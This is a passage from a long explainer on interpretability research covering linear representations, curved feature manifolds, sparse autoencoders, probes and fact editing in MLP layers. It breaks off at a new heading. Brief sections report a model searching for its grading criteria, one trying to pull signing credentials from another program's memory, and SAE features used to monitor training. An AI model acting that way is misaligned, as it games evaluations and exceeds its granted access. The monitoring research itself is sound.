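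The most detailed case is about line breaks. In fixed-width text, such as old emails, a model has to predict when the next word will not fit on the line. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this when its only input is a sequence of tokens. A linear probe predicted the number of characters so far on the line with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect). Many researchers would have stopped there and concluded that the model represents character count as a direction.

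But when Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages traced a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95 per cent of their variation. Deleting those dimensions made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on anything else. Replacing the average for one count with the average for another changed where the model broke the line.

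The curve helps the model detect when a line of text is nearly full. To do this, the model has to compare the current character count with the line's width, and attention heads compare things by dot products. If both numbers lay on a straight line, the dot product would grow as either number grew. On a curve, it can peak when the two numbers are a certain distance apart. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that rotate one curve against the other so that the dot product peaks a set number of characters before the end of the line. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of the characters left. A straight line would also have to squeeze 150 counts so close together that neighbours would be hard to tell apart, while giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions.

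### What the curves are made of

Defenders of the hypothesis have several replies. The simplest is to drop the claim that each feature is a single direction but keep the claim that features add together. Engels and colleagues accept that their circles are linear in the sense that each lies in a flat plane, and they propose a version of superposition in which an activation is a sum of small multi-dimensional features. This keeps most of the mathematics but changes the metaphor, because "Tuesday-ness" is now a position in a plane rather than a distance along an arrow.

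Another reply is that a circle can be an arrangement of ordinary one-dimensional features. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress and rebuild lists of which words appear in Wikipedia passages. Each month was a separate feature, either present or absent, yet the months formed a circle inside the network.

The cause was correlation between features. In the example with dogs, tax and snow, interference was only a nuisance, but it can help when two features tend to occur together. Suppose "December" and "Christmas" have vectors with a squared length of 0.7 and a dot product of 0.3. When both words are present, each gets a reading of 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, which is correct. When December appears alone, Christmas gets a false reading of 0.3, which a later step has to suppress. Neighbouring months share much of their vocabulary,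 so the same effect favours placing their vectors close together, which produces a ring.

In a simpler experiment with 12 artificial features, Prieto and colleagues found that the network arranged the features in a ring when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with twelve, it gave each feature a direction perpendicular to all the others.

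Word counts alone can produce the circle, without a neural network. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) counts how often the names of the months appear near each other in 17 million words of Wikipedia, after removing most uses of "may" as a verb. A standard decomposition of the resulting 12-by-12 table puts the months on a circle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives such a shape from the simple assumption that each seasonal word is most common at one time of year and becomes less common away from it. Finding a calendar circle in a model is therefore weak evidence that the model performs a circular computation. It is much stronger evidence if changing the model's position on the circle changes its answer.

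The intervention by Engels and colleagues shows that the model reads the starting day from the circle, but the model could then add the two days some other way. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites a finding by Feucht and colleagues that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle and do the calculation by other means.

Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moves the activation slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that the ring of days represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues also tested this in three models and report detailed results for Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, where neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as much. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted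 hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally strong push in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours.

When a sentence was undecided between two days, the activation mostly stayed in line with one of them and moved towards the centre, so the gaps between days didn't represent doubt either. The days seem to be seven separate states that happen to sit in a circle, which fits the account based on correlated features quite well.

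Weekdays may be an unusually favourable case for that account, since there are only seven of them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) studies continuous quantities, such as temperature and colour, and finds that models' outputs change smoothly as the activations move along the curve. Prieto and colleagues likewise make an exception for features that encode a value rather than the presence of something, because these can have a structured shape even when the features are uncorrelated.

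Character counts are a quantity of this kind, and for them the two descriptions are nearly interchangeable. Gurnee and colleagues found ten sparse features that each respond to a range of counts, for instance 35 to 55 characters, with the next one covering 45 to 65. Usually about two are active at once. Adding the features in the right proportions reproduces the curve closely, with slight kinks, so the directions description holds as an approximation. But the rotation that explains how the model detects the end of a line is easy to see in the curve and hard to see in a list of ten features and their many interactions. However, researchers need to know which quantity to look for before they can draw the curve, while they can find the ten features with a sparse autoencoder without knowing this in advance.

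A model may also store a curve but use only a straight part of it. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports that the language model Qwen uses linear representations to decide which of two numbers is larger, even though the numbers lie on a curved surface. One direction is enough for this task because only size matters, while addition and line-breaking need finer distinctions. This evidence suggests that a plot of the activations can't establish the shape of a representation, because the shape that matters depends on the calculation.

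### What would count against it?

The strong version now looks false for models in general, at least if a direction means a single line. The weak version is hard to refute because anyone who finds a feature that is not a direction can always conclude that it wasn't one of the "some". Lee and colleagues doubt that such a claim deserves to be called a hypothesis. They counted 2 new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many of the 2025 papers cite the hypothesis to justify a linear method without testing it.

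They argue that the question makes sense only after a researcher has fixed the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the dataset. The claim about formation is then that some linear probe can recover the feature on that dataset with an average error below a stated limit. The separate claim about use is that changing the representation in a specified way changes the model's output in the way the feature predicts. Othello shows why the definition of the feature must be fixed, and the word analogies show why the dataset must be. The model must be fixed because researchers who study language models regularly have to start again with a new one.

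This proposal makes individual claims testable, but it does not settle the dispute over curves. The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku would qualify as linearly represented under any reasonably generous error limit, because a linear probe predicts it so well. The weekdays would also qualify if the probe has to predict two coordinates on a circle instead of one number, as the probe that Engels and colleagues trained does. The definition requires only that a linear probe can extract the information, so anyone who also means that the information lies along a line has to add that to the claim.

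The proposal also loses much of the metaphor's appeal. If neural networks in general represent features as directions, researchers know what to expect in a model nobody has examined. They cannot infer this from a claim about one feature at one layer of one model. A theory that predicted which combinations are linear would restore some of that generality. The frequency of word pairs in the training data is one possible predictor, though Lee and colleagues note that nobody has established that it is the cause.

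### Writing and reading directions

Even when the linear equations hold exactly, "the direction of a feature" can refer to two different vectors. Garg and colleagues distinguish the vector a that a feature adds to the activation from the vector b used to read the feature from the activation. These vectors can differ, although they were the same in the example with dogs, tax and snow.

Suppose a model writes "cat" as the vector (1, 0) and "happy" as (10, 1). These vectors are less than 6 degrees apart, so they look almost like the same feature. Yet the probe vectors (1, −10) for cat and (0, 1) for happy separate them perfectly, because each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's writing vector. A text with both features has the activation (11, 1), and the probes read 11 − 10 = 1 for cat and 1 for happy. Each feature's probe is about 84 degrees from its own writing vector.

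Garg and colleagues proved that the same thing is possible on a large scale, with every feature's writing and reading directions nearly perpendicular, but they did not measure it in a language model. They also proved that the two directions must line up again if all the vectors have lengths close to 1. In the example, the probe for cat has a length of about 10, so an error of 0.1 in the second entry of the activation changes the reading by a full point. Activations in a real model are noisy, which is some reason to expect that it would not use such extreme arrangements.

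The distinction matters for anyone who finds a direction with a probe and then uses it to steer. To add "cat" without affecting "happy", a researcher has to add the writing vector (1, 0). Adding the probe vector (1, −10) changes both. Sadeghi and Becker looked for this difference in versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, using truthfulness and sentiment. They tried many directions, ranging from the mean difference, which is the average activation for, say, true answers minus the average for false ones, to a direction that also corrects for how much activations vary within each group, which helps a probe ignore irrelevant variation. They adjusted the strength of each direction so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally.

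The best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. The two directions therefore differ consistently, though this result does not show that they are close to perpendicular.

However, the mean difference is not always the better choice for steering. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studies which of two conflicting instructions a model follows. The mean difference separated the cases best but steered poorly, raising the score for successful steering only from 0.132 to 0.156, with some refusals and repetition. The average of four separately trained probes raised it to 0.530. Researchers who want to control a model with a direction still have to test whether it works.

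## What did the directions picture lead researchers to build, and what did they miss?

Lee and colleagues found that the number of new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" rose from 2 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. They also sorted part of this literature by how each paper uses the hypothesis. Of the 20 papers that test it, 11 report supporting examples, six report counterexamples, and three study when it holds or apply statistical tests. Thirty-eight papers cite it to justify a linear tool, and only two of those also test it. Lee and colleagues accept what the 38 papers observed, but point out that a researcher who never tries a non-linear method can't know whether it would have worked better.

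These counts alone don't show that the hypothesis set the research agenda. The sparse autoencoder is better evidence because almost every step of the method depends on an assumption from the directions picture.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe can find a direction only for a property that somebody has already thought of and labelled, but a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. Researchers record a model's activations at one layer on a large body of text and train the autoencoder to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few dictionary vectors.

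In the earlier two-dimensional example, suppose training has produced a dictionary with dogs at (1, 0), tax at (−0.5, 0.87) and snow at (−0.5, −0.87), and the activation to rewrite is (1, 0).

For each feature, the encoder takes the dot product of the activation with a reading vector, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. If the reading vectors match the dictionary and the constants are zero, the readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5 become strengths of 1, 0 and 0. This step assumes that one dot product is enough to detect a feature.

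The decoder multiplies each dictionary vector by its strength and adds the results, which here gives back (1, 0). Researchers who use this design assume that activations are sums of fixed vectors. They also assume superposition, so they usually make the dictionary several times larger than the number of dimensions.

Training adjusts both parts to make this quantity small, on average over many activations:

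squared error + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m),

where the error is the difference between the original activation and the rewritten one, and each z is a feature's strength. The second term is the sparsity penalty. Without it, the autoencoder could equally well describe (1, 0) as two parts dogs, one part tax and one part snow, which add up to the same vector. Those strengths total 4 instead of 1, so the penalty favours the simpler description. It assumes that few features are present at once.

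The penalty also shrinks the strengths. If λ is 0.2, the best strength for dogs is 0.9 instead of 1, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the added error. Barez and colleagues describe several designs that avoid this shrinkage. One drops the penalty and keeps only the largest strengths, commonly 32 to 150 of them.

The result is a numbered list of unnamed vectors. To label one, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly, and a person or a language model describes what those passages have in common. Labelling assumes that each vector stands for something a person could name.

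Neuroscientists were using sparse dictionaries in the 1990s, before the hypothesis was proposed. They used them to break natural images into pieces, and the pieces resembled the patterns cells in the visual cortex respond to. The directions picture gave researchers a reason to apply the method to language models, and to hope that the dictionary would list the features a model really uses.

### What the dictionaries found

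This method produced the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet without anyone labelling texts about the bridge. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) also describes features related to honesty in the same model. When researchers asked the model to forget a word, it claimed it had, although a transformer cannot forget part of its input on request. A feature associated with internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the answer. When the researchers held this feature at twice its normal maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. Activating a feature for openness and honesty also led to an accurate answer.

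Steering a model strongly can make it less capable. Anthropic tested 29 features at nine steering strengths between −20 and 20, and the model's score on a broad knowledge test held up only between about −5 and 5.

Anthropic has since used sparse autoencoders to monitor training. For Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, it selected features for concepts such as deception and cheating on tasks, then flagged transcripts in which any of them was unusually active. In one flagged episode, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for its grading criteria, which it eventually found. The features can help reviewers find behaviour worth examining, but measuring how much behaviour this method misses would require transcripts that people had checked by other means.

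### Splitting, absorption and random seeds

If a model has one true list of features, a larger dictionary should keep the entries of a smaller one and add rarer ones. Many entries do persist, as Peng and colleagues found, but others split. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for "bank" that becomes separate features for investment banks and river banks, which seems like an improvement. A larger dictionary may instead produce features that respond to the word "bank" in any context. Researchers can't tell from the training objective which dictionary size matches the model.

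A related problem, absorption, follows from the sparsity penalty. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short", with perpendicular vectors of length 1. Describing the token "short" with both at strength 1 incurs a penalty of 2. A single vector of length 1 pointing halfway between them can describe the same activation at strength 1.41, which reduces the penalty to 1.41. Training therefore favours a "short" feature that includes starting with S, and the general feature doesn't activate on that word. This is a serious fault for anyone using features as alarms, because a general feature for deception could likewise fail to activate when a more specific feature has absorbed part of it.

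Dictionaries also depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, which sets their starting weights. With dictionaries of 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent were shared across seeds. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to break up activations, but that researchers should not treat it as a complete list of what the model uses.

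Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial defence. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and checked how often each feature had a close match in the other runs. On average, a feature reappeared about 75 per cent of the time. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few fell in between. The 75 per cent average may be higher partly because the model was older and smaller and the dictionary was an eighth of the size.

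The unstable features also mattered less. They were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens, against 0.44 per cent for the stable ones, and were more often about fragments of words. Deleting them did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers deleted four times as many to offset their lower activity. Although the individual vectors changed from run to run, together they covered much the same region of activation space. When Gerasimov and colleagues built a new dictionary from the features that recurred most often, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one.

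This recurrence answers the worry that the dictionaries are mostly noise. It doesn't show that the model itself uses these features, because the training objective may produce the same artefact every time. Absorption, for example, lowers the sparsity penalty whatever the seed.

A plausible label is also poor evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the blogger agarriga discusses an experiment by Heap and colleagues in which automatic labelling seemed to work as well on networks with random weights, which have learned no concepts, as on trained ones. agarriga reasonably blames the labelling more than the autoencoders, but the labels are weak evidence in either case.

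### What did Google DeepMind give up?

A tool with these faults can still be useful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this on a practical task, detecting when a user intends harm, and reported the results in a March 2025 post. They trained detectors for the model Gemma 2 9B on about 4,000 prompts, then tested them on different datasets with new jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get round a model's refusals. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat an alarming text in capitals.

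The team expected sparse features to have an advantage here, because a detector that relies on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. But an ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new data. A detector based on a single feature could not fit even the training examples. One based on about 20 features could, but did distinctly worse on the new data. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on autoencoder reconstructions than on the original activations, which suggests that reconstruction lost some of the relevant information.

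The autoencoders did help the team notice that prompts from one source had different formatting, such as closing brackets, which could have triggered a detector meant to respond to intent. Smith and colleagues thought they could probably have found the difference without the autoencoders, given more time.

Accounts differ on what the team decided. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) describes it as deprioritising work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), while agarriga writes that the team was stopping that work and turning to probes. In its own post, the team wrote more narrowly that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", meaning research on understanding and improving SAEs, and would keep them as a tool. It planned to compare the internals of different models, study models trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason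 before answering. It recommended probes for low-compute monitoring but did not list them among its new research directions.

Smith and colleagues called their own results disheartening but not enough by themselves to justify the change of course. They also cited other groups' disappointing results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, and speculated that the field had invested too much in sparse autoencoders.

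Later in 2025, the Google DeepMind team announced a broader change, from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability", which means choosing safety problems first and measuring progress on them. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) supported this change with a case at Anthropic in which simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

Linear probes and simple steering, which performed best in these comparisons, also use directions. The harmful-intent result is therefore evidence against the hope that a sparse autoencoder will identify the right directions in advance, but it doesn't undermine the weaker claim that some useful properties lie along directions.

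### A dispute over the test

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the experiment was a poor test of sparse autoencoders. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not yield better detectors than an ordinary probe, because there was no strong reason to think that using fewer concepts makes a detector more reliable on new data. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one suggested that the autoencoder had failed to find the right concepts.

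Both points have some merit. A probe is trained on labelled examples of the property it has to detect, so it starts with an advantage. But if harmful intent is one of the model's basic concepts, a good dictionary should have a single feature for it, and that feature should at least work on the training examples. The disagreement depends largely on whether harmful intent is a basic concept for the model or a mixture of many concepts, and Smith and colleagues could not tell which.

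Marks prefers a different kind of task, in which people read the features and decide which to delete. In one of his own projects, researchers worked on a classifier that relied partly on gender to predict people's occupations. They reduced this reliance by removing features related to gender, without needing examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work well too, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

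He and a member of the DeepMind team nevertheless agreed on a more modest description of sparse autoencoders, comparing them to clustering, a family of methods that sort data into groups that need not exist independently of the method. Someone who thinks of a dictionary as a set of clusters has no reason to expect every random seed to produce the same dictionary, or to hope that a complete list of a model's dangerous features will prove it safe. Marks thinks many researchers had that hope. The choice of comparison plausibly affected how much they invested in sparse autoencoders, although either comparison could have led them to build one.

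### When the label misleads

A sensible label can mislead, as an incident with an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview shows. The model had been asked to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but it lacked the necessary credentials. It searched the system for them and eventually tried to extract them from another program's memory. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search.

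Anthropic's researchers found that the model searched for credentials less often whether they weakened or strengthened the feature. When they weakened it, the model tried to complete the task by ordinary means. Strengthening it reduced the search because the model more often declared the task unsafe and refused to continue. In some other situations, a moderate increase led to more misconduct and a larger increase led to less. Only some of these results fit the simplest reading of the feature's label, which is that strengthening the feature should make the model more reckless and weakening it should make the model safer.

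Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky action and the fact that it is bad. A slight increase may make the action more likely, while a large one triggers refusal. If that is right, the label correctly described the texts that activate the feature, but not how the rest of the model uses it. Picturing a direction as a dial for one concept hides this, because turning a dial further should give more of the same effect. Anyone who wants to make a model safer by suppressing a feature has to test several strengths of suppression in several situations.

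### A paradigm in crisis, or no paradigm?

Researchers often call interpretability pre-paradigmatic, borrowing from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn. In Kuhn's account, scientists in a mature field share a paradigm, a set of assumptions and exemplary solutions that guides which problems they work on. Results that don't fit the paradigm accumulate until it enters a crisis, and a new one may replace it.

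Lee Sharkey, first author on *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), rejects the label "pre-paradigmatic". In a separate 2025 essay, *Mech Interp Is Not Pre-Paradigmatic*, he argues that the field has always had a paradigm, inherited largely from neuroscience, and has gone through two waves. In the first, researchers tried to explain networks neuron by neuron, until they found too many neurons that respond to several unrelated things. In the second, they explained those neurons by superposition and hoped sparse autoencoders would separate what the neurons mixed. He thinks the second wave is now in crisis.

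Critics doubt that the paradigm was ever sound. According to the AI Frontiers commentary, the whole project has failed to provide insight into AI behaviour because its founding assumption is flawed. Lee and colleagues are harsh only about papers that use the linear representation hypothesis as a slogan, whose claims they call "not even wrong", in the physicist Wolfgang Pauli's phrase.

The history of sparse autoencoders supports Sharkey up to a point. Splitting and unstable dictionaries troubled researchers because many expected one correct list of concepts, and a field without shared expectations would have had no reason to be surprised. But researchers never agreed on which result would make them give up that expectation. Smith and colleagues doubt that such true concepts exist, while others keep improving the autoencoders. This looks more like a shared set of tools with a loosely stated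 theory than a paradigm in Kuhn's full sense.

### Changing the model or dividing up its weights

Some alternatives keep the dictionary but change what it describes. A transcoder, for example, learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so its features describe a step in the computation rather than a single set of activations. Researchers have used these features to trace circuits.

Other researchers change the model to fit the dictionary. Barez and colleagues describe work in which researchers train a language model further, together with a sparse autoencoder, while pushing the dictionary vectors towards being perpendicular. Each activation then has a single correct description, which a good autoencoder can recover. If this works without making the model less capable, the directions picture would become a specification for building networks rather than a hypothesis about them,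 though researchers would still learn little about models trained in the usual way.

Parameter decomposition, Sharkey's candidate for a third wave, starts from the weights instead of the activations. It tries to split a network's weights into components that add up to the original, so that each component is simple and only a few are needed for any one input. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by the matrix on the left:

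| Whole matrix | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 1, −1 | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |

For the input (1, 1), component A produces the layer's entire output, (2, 0), so component B could be deleted. For the input (1, −1), the output is (0, 2), and only B is needed. The two components are separate mechanisms in the sense that each can produce its output without the other. Activations don't have to be sums of dictionary vectors, so a mechanism could in principle handle a circle or a curve without splitting it into pieces.

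Sharkey and several colleagues published a first version in January 2025 and tested it on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. It recovered most of them, but it took a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. A revised method from June 2025 randomly removes components that seem unnecessary for an input and checks that the output stays the same. It worked on somewhat larger toy networks.

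The approach also compares a network to a machine with separable parts. Its requirement that few components be needed at once plays much the same role as the sparsity penalty in an autoencoder. Researchers must still decide how finely to divide the weights, so some form of splitting may return.

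## Do MLP layers work as key-value memories?

According to an influential comparison, a language model's MLP layers work as a kind of memory in which each entry responds to a pattern in the text and adds some information. This memory is already part of the model, unlike a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, which researchers have to train separately. MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights, so the comparison is a claim about what most of the model does.

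A key-value memory stores pairs of vectors. To look something up, a program compares a query vector with every key and returns a blend of the values, weighted toward those whose keys match best. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) argued that an MLP layer does nearly the same thing. Attention heads also have keys and values, but those are different vectors.

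### Two neurons by hand

An MLP layer consists of units, or neurons, and each neuron has two vectors of weights. The layer takes the dot product of its input with the neuron's first vector, the key, and replaces a negative result with zero. It then multiplies the neuron's second vector, the value, by that number. The output is the sum over all the neurons:

output = f(x·k₁) v₁ + f(x·k₂) v₂ + … + f(x·k_m) v_m,

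where x is the input, each k is a key, each v is a value, and f replaces negatives with zero. Many recent models use a more elaborate f, but the sum has the same form.

Suppose a layer has two neurons. Neuron A has the key (1, 0) and the value (0, 3), and neuron B has the key (−1, 1) and the value (4, 0). A large first entry in the layer's output favours "Paris" as the next word, and a large second entry favours "Dublin".

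| Input | Match with key A | Match with key B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | −1, so 0 | 2 × (0, 3) = (0, 6) |
| (1, 3) | 1 | 2 | 1 × (0, 3) + 2 × (4, 0) = (8, 3) |

Only neuron A responds to the first input, and the layer favours Dublin. Both neurons respond to the second, and the layer favours Paris but also gives Dublin some support. In a standard key-value memory, softmax makes the match scores add up to one, so raising one lowers the others. An MLP layer has no such step, so any number of entries can respond strongly at once.

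This calculation doesn't depend on what the vectors mean, so we could fill both matrices with random numbers and still call their rows keys and values. The toy transformer that completed "The sky is" had a single neuron with the key (1, 1) and the value (1, 0), but nobody would say it stored a fact. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) notes that the transformer's inventors mentioned this interpretation in 2017, and derives a similar one for any linear layer trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights.

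The equation is therefore not evidence that a layer is a memory. The testable claim is that individual keys respond to patterns a person can recognise, and that their values promote words that fit those patterns.

### What did the annotators find?

Geva and colleagues tested this on a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons in each layer. They picked ten keys per layer at random, 160 in all, and found the 25 training passages that matched each key most strongly. Graduate students looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Between 65 and 80 per cent of the passages fitted a pattern. A key in the fifth layer responded mainly to passages ending in the word "press", and one in the last layer to passages about television shows. Lower layers mostly matched surface patterns like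 a shared last word, while upper layers mostly matched topics.

The students saw only the strongest matches, and the study did not compare the trained model with an untrained one. Even a key made of random numbers must match some passages better than others. In the lowest layers, its best matches could share a last word, because passages that end in the same word start with the same token vector at that position. The surface patterns in the lowest layers are therefore weaker evidence of learning than the topics in the upper layers.

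The values fitted the comparison less well. To read a value as a prediction, the researchers scored it against the vocabulary, as a model does with its final vector. They then checked whether its top-scoring word came next in the passage that best matched the key. In the first ten layers this almost never happened, and in the upper layers the rate rose to 3.5 per cent. Chance would give 0.0004 per cent, so the link is real, but this strict test found it in few entries.

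A single entry also rarely determined a layer's prediction. A typical text activated between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any of its entries. When an entry and its layer agreed, the word was usually very common, such as "the" or "of". The original study described a layer's output as a blend of hundreds of entries, but in much of the later work researchers looked for single facts in a few entries.

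### Four neurons per fact

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched for the entries that express particular facts in BERT, an earlier language model that fills in blanks. For the prompt "The capital of Ireland is ___", they raised one neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps, measuring at each step how sensitive the probability of "Dublin" was to that neuron. They repeated this for every neuron and for several wordings, and kept the neurons that scored highly on most wordings, to exclude those that respond to a particular phrasing.

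"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" reports an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact, out of nearly 37,000 neurons in the model. The average is low partly by design, because the method adjusts the cut-off until the average for each relation (such as "capital of") falls between two and five. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts about the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts about different relations shared only 0.09.

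When Dai and colleagues set a fact's neurons to zero, the probability of the right answer fell by 29 per cent on average, and when they doubled them, it rose by 31 per cent. The neurons clearly contribute to the answer, but most of its probability remains without them. Dai and colleagues also tried to rewrite facts by subtracting the old answer's word vector from the neurons' values and adding eight times the new answer's vector. The new answer became the model's first choice in 34 per cent of cases, compared with none when they changed random neurons.

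*Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* (2024) extends the key-value memory comparison to speech, and *Looking into Black Box Code Language Models* (2024) extends it to program code. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) looks for knowledge neurons in a model that processes both text and images.

### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

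Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, turned the comparison into a more precise tool. They began by asking where a model recalls a fact, using a form of activation patching called causal tracing, which takes three runs:

1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", while the researchers record its activations.
2. They add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", and the model usually gets the answer wrong.
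3. They repeat the noisy run but restore one activation to its recorded value, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the residual stream only at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, MLP outputs accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention outputs for 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP layers recall properties of the subject, and that attention later copies them to the end of the sentence.

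Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second matrix of one MLP layer as the memory. The key is the pattern of activity across all the layer's neurons when the model processes "Space Needle", and the value is the layer's whole output. One entry can therefore involve thousands of neurons, unlike in the memory Geva and colleagues described, where each neuron has its own entry.

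To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first searches for an output vector that makes the model predict "Paris" in several contexts. It then changes the matrix so that the Space Needle's key produces that vector. Suppose the key is (1, 0), the matrix turns it into (2, 0), and the desired output is (0, 2). The edit must add (−2, 2) to the output. In the simplest version, the output for every other key changes by the same vector in proportion to that key's dot product with (1, 0), so a subject with the key (0.6, 0.8) gets an unwanted (−1.2, 1.2). ROME reduces this side effect by using statistics from Wikipedia text to find the edit that changes the outputs for other keys least, but it cannot generally eliminate it when there are more keys than dimensions.

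A successor called MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and can insert many facts at once. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) lists ROME, MEMIT and two newer methods, AlphaEdit and PMET, as depending on assumptions about how models store facts.

ROME's design clearly relied on the memory comparison, because its formula comes from the 1970s theory of linear associative memories. But researchers may not have needed the comparison to edit facts. On a standard test, ordinary fine-tuning of one layer produced the desired answer 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with 99.8 per cent for ROME. On a harder test, Meng and colleagues found that ROME both applied the change to new wordings and left other facts alone, while rival methods did only one of the two.

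The same theory can treat any linear map as a memory. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to several matrices in Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer.

### Edits that work in the wrong place

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing the model there should work best. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts known to the language model GPT-J. ROME and MEMIT usually edit somewhere between layers 4 and 9, but for many of these facts tracing pointed to earlier or later layers.

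Hase and colleagues edited each fact at nine layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, edits worked slightly worse on facts with a stronger trace.

Tracing predicted little of ROME's success partly because ROME scored above 96 per cent on average at every layer tested except the last. With other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it, the choice of layer explained less of the variation in success, 58.5 per cent on average, but tracing still added at most about 3 percentage points.

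Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. The way ROME chooses the new value suggests another explanation. It searches for a layer output that makes the model produce "Paris", and such an output may exist at almost every layer, whether or not that layer helped produce "Seattle".

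Under both explanations, a successful edit is poor evidence that the original fact was in that layer, although many studies had used edits as such evidence. Tracing measures where information about Seattle is in the activations during one run, while editing finds weights that can override it. The old information may still be elsewhere in the model.

### Grammar neurons and implied facts

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, took the search for knowledge neurons, which is meant to locate facts such as the capital of Ireland, and applied it to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron shared by the singular "this" and "that" and another shared by the plural "these" and "those". They conclude that MLP weights store "token expression patterns", which do not amount to knowledge. The finding shows that the method fails to single out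 facts, but it doesn't refute the comparison to a memory, because a memory could hold grammar as well as facts.

They also tested whether edits carry over to statements that obviously follow from them. A model edited to say that the capital of Canada is Rome should also say that Rome is the capital of Canada. A model that says dentists treat toothaches should also say that they treat tooth pain. The editing method ROME did poorly on both reversed facts and synonyms. In an earlier test by Yao and colleagues, an edit changed the university that Watts Humphrey attended from Trinity College to Harvard, so the model should also have changed the city where he studied from Dublin to Boston. Editing methods succeeded about 90 per cent of the time on rephrased questions but only about 50 per cent of the time on implied facts like this one.

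An ordinary database could fail these tests too, because changing the row for Canada's capital would not change a separate row about Rome. The failures are therefore stronger evidence against the claim that an edit changes a model's knowledge than against the claim that the model has a memory. Somebody who corrects a fact this way also has to find and correct its consequences without an index of them.

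### What happens after many edits?

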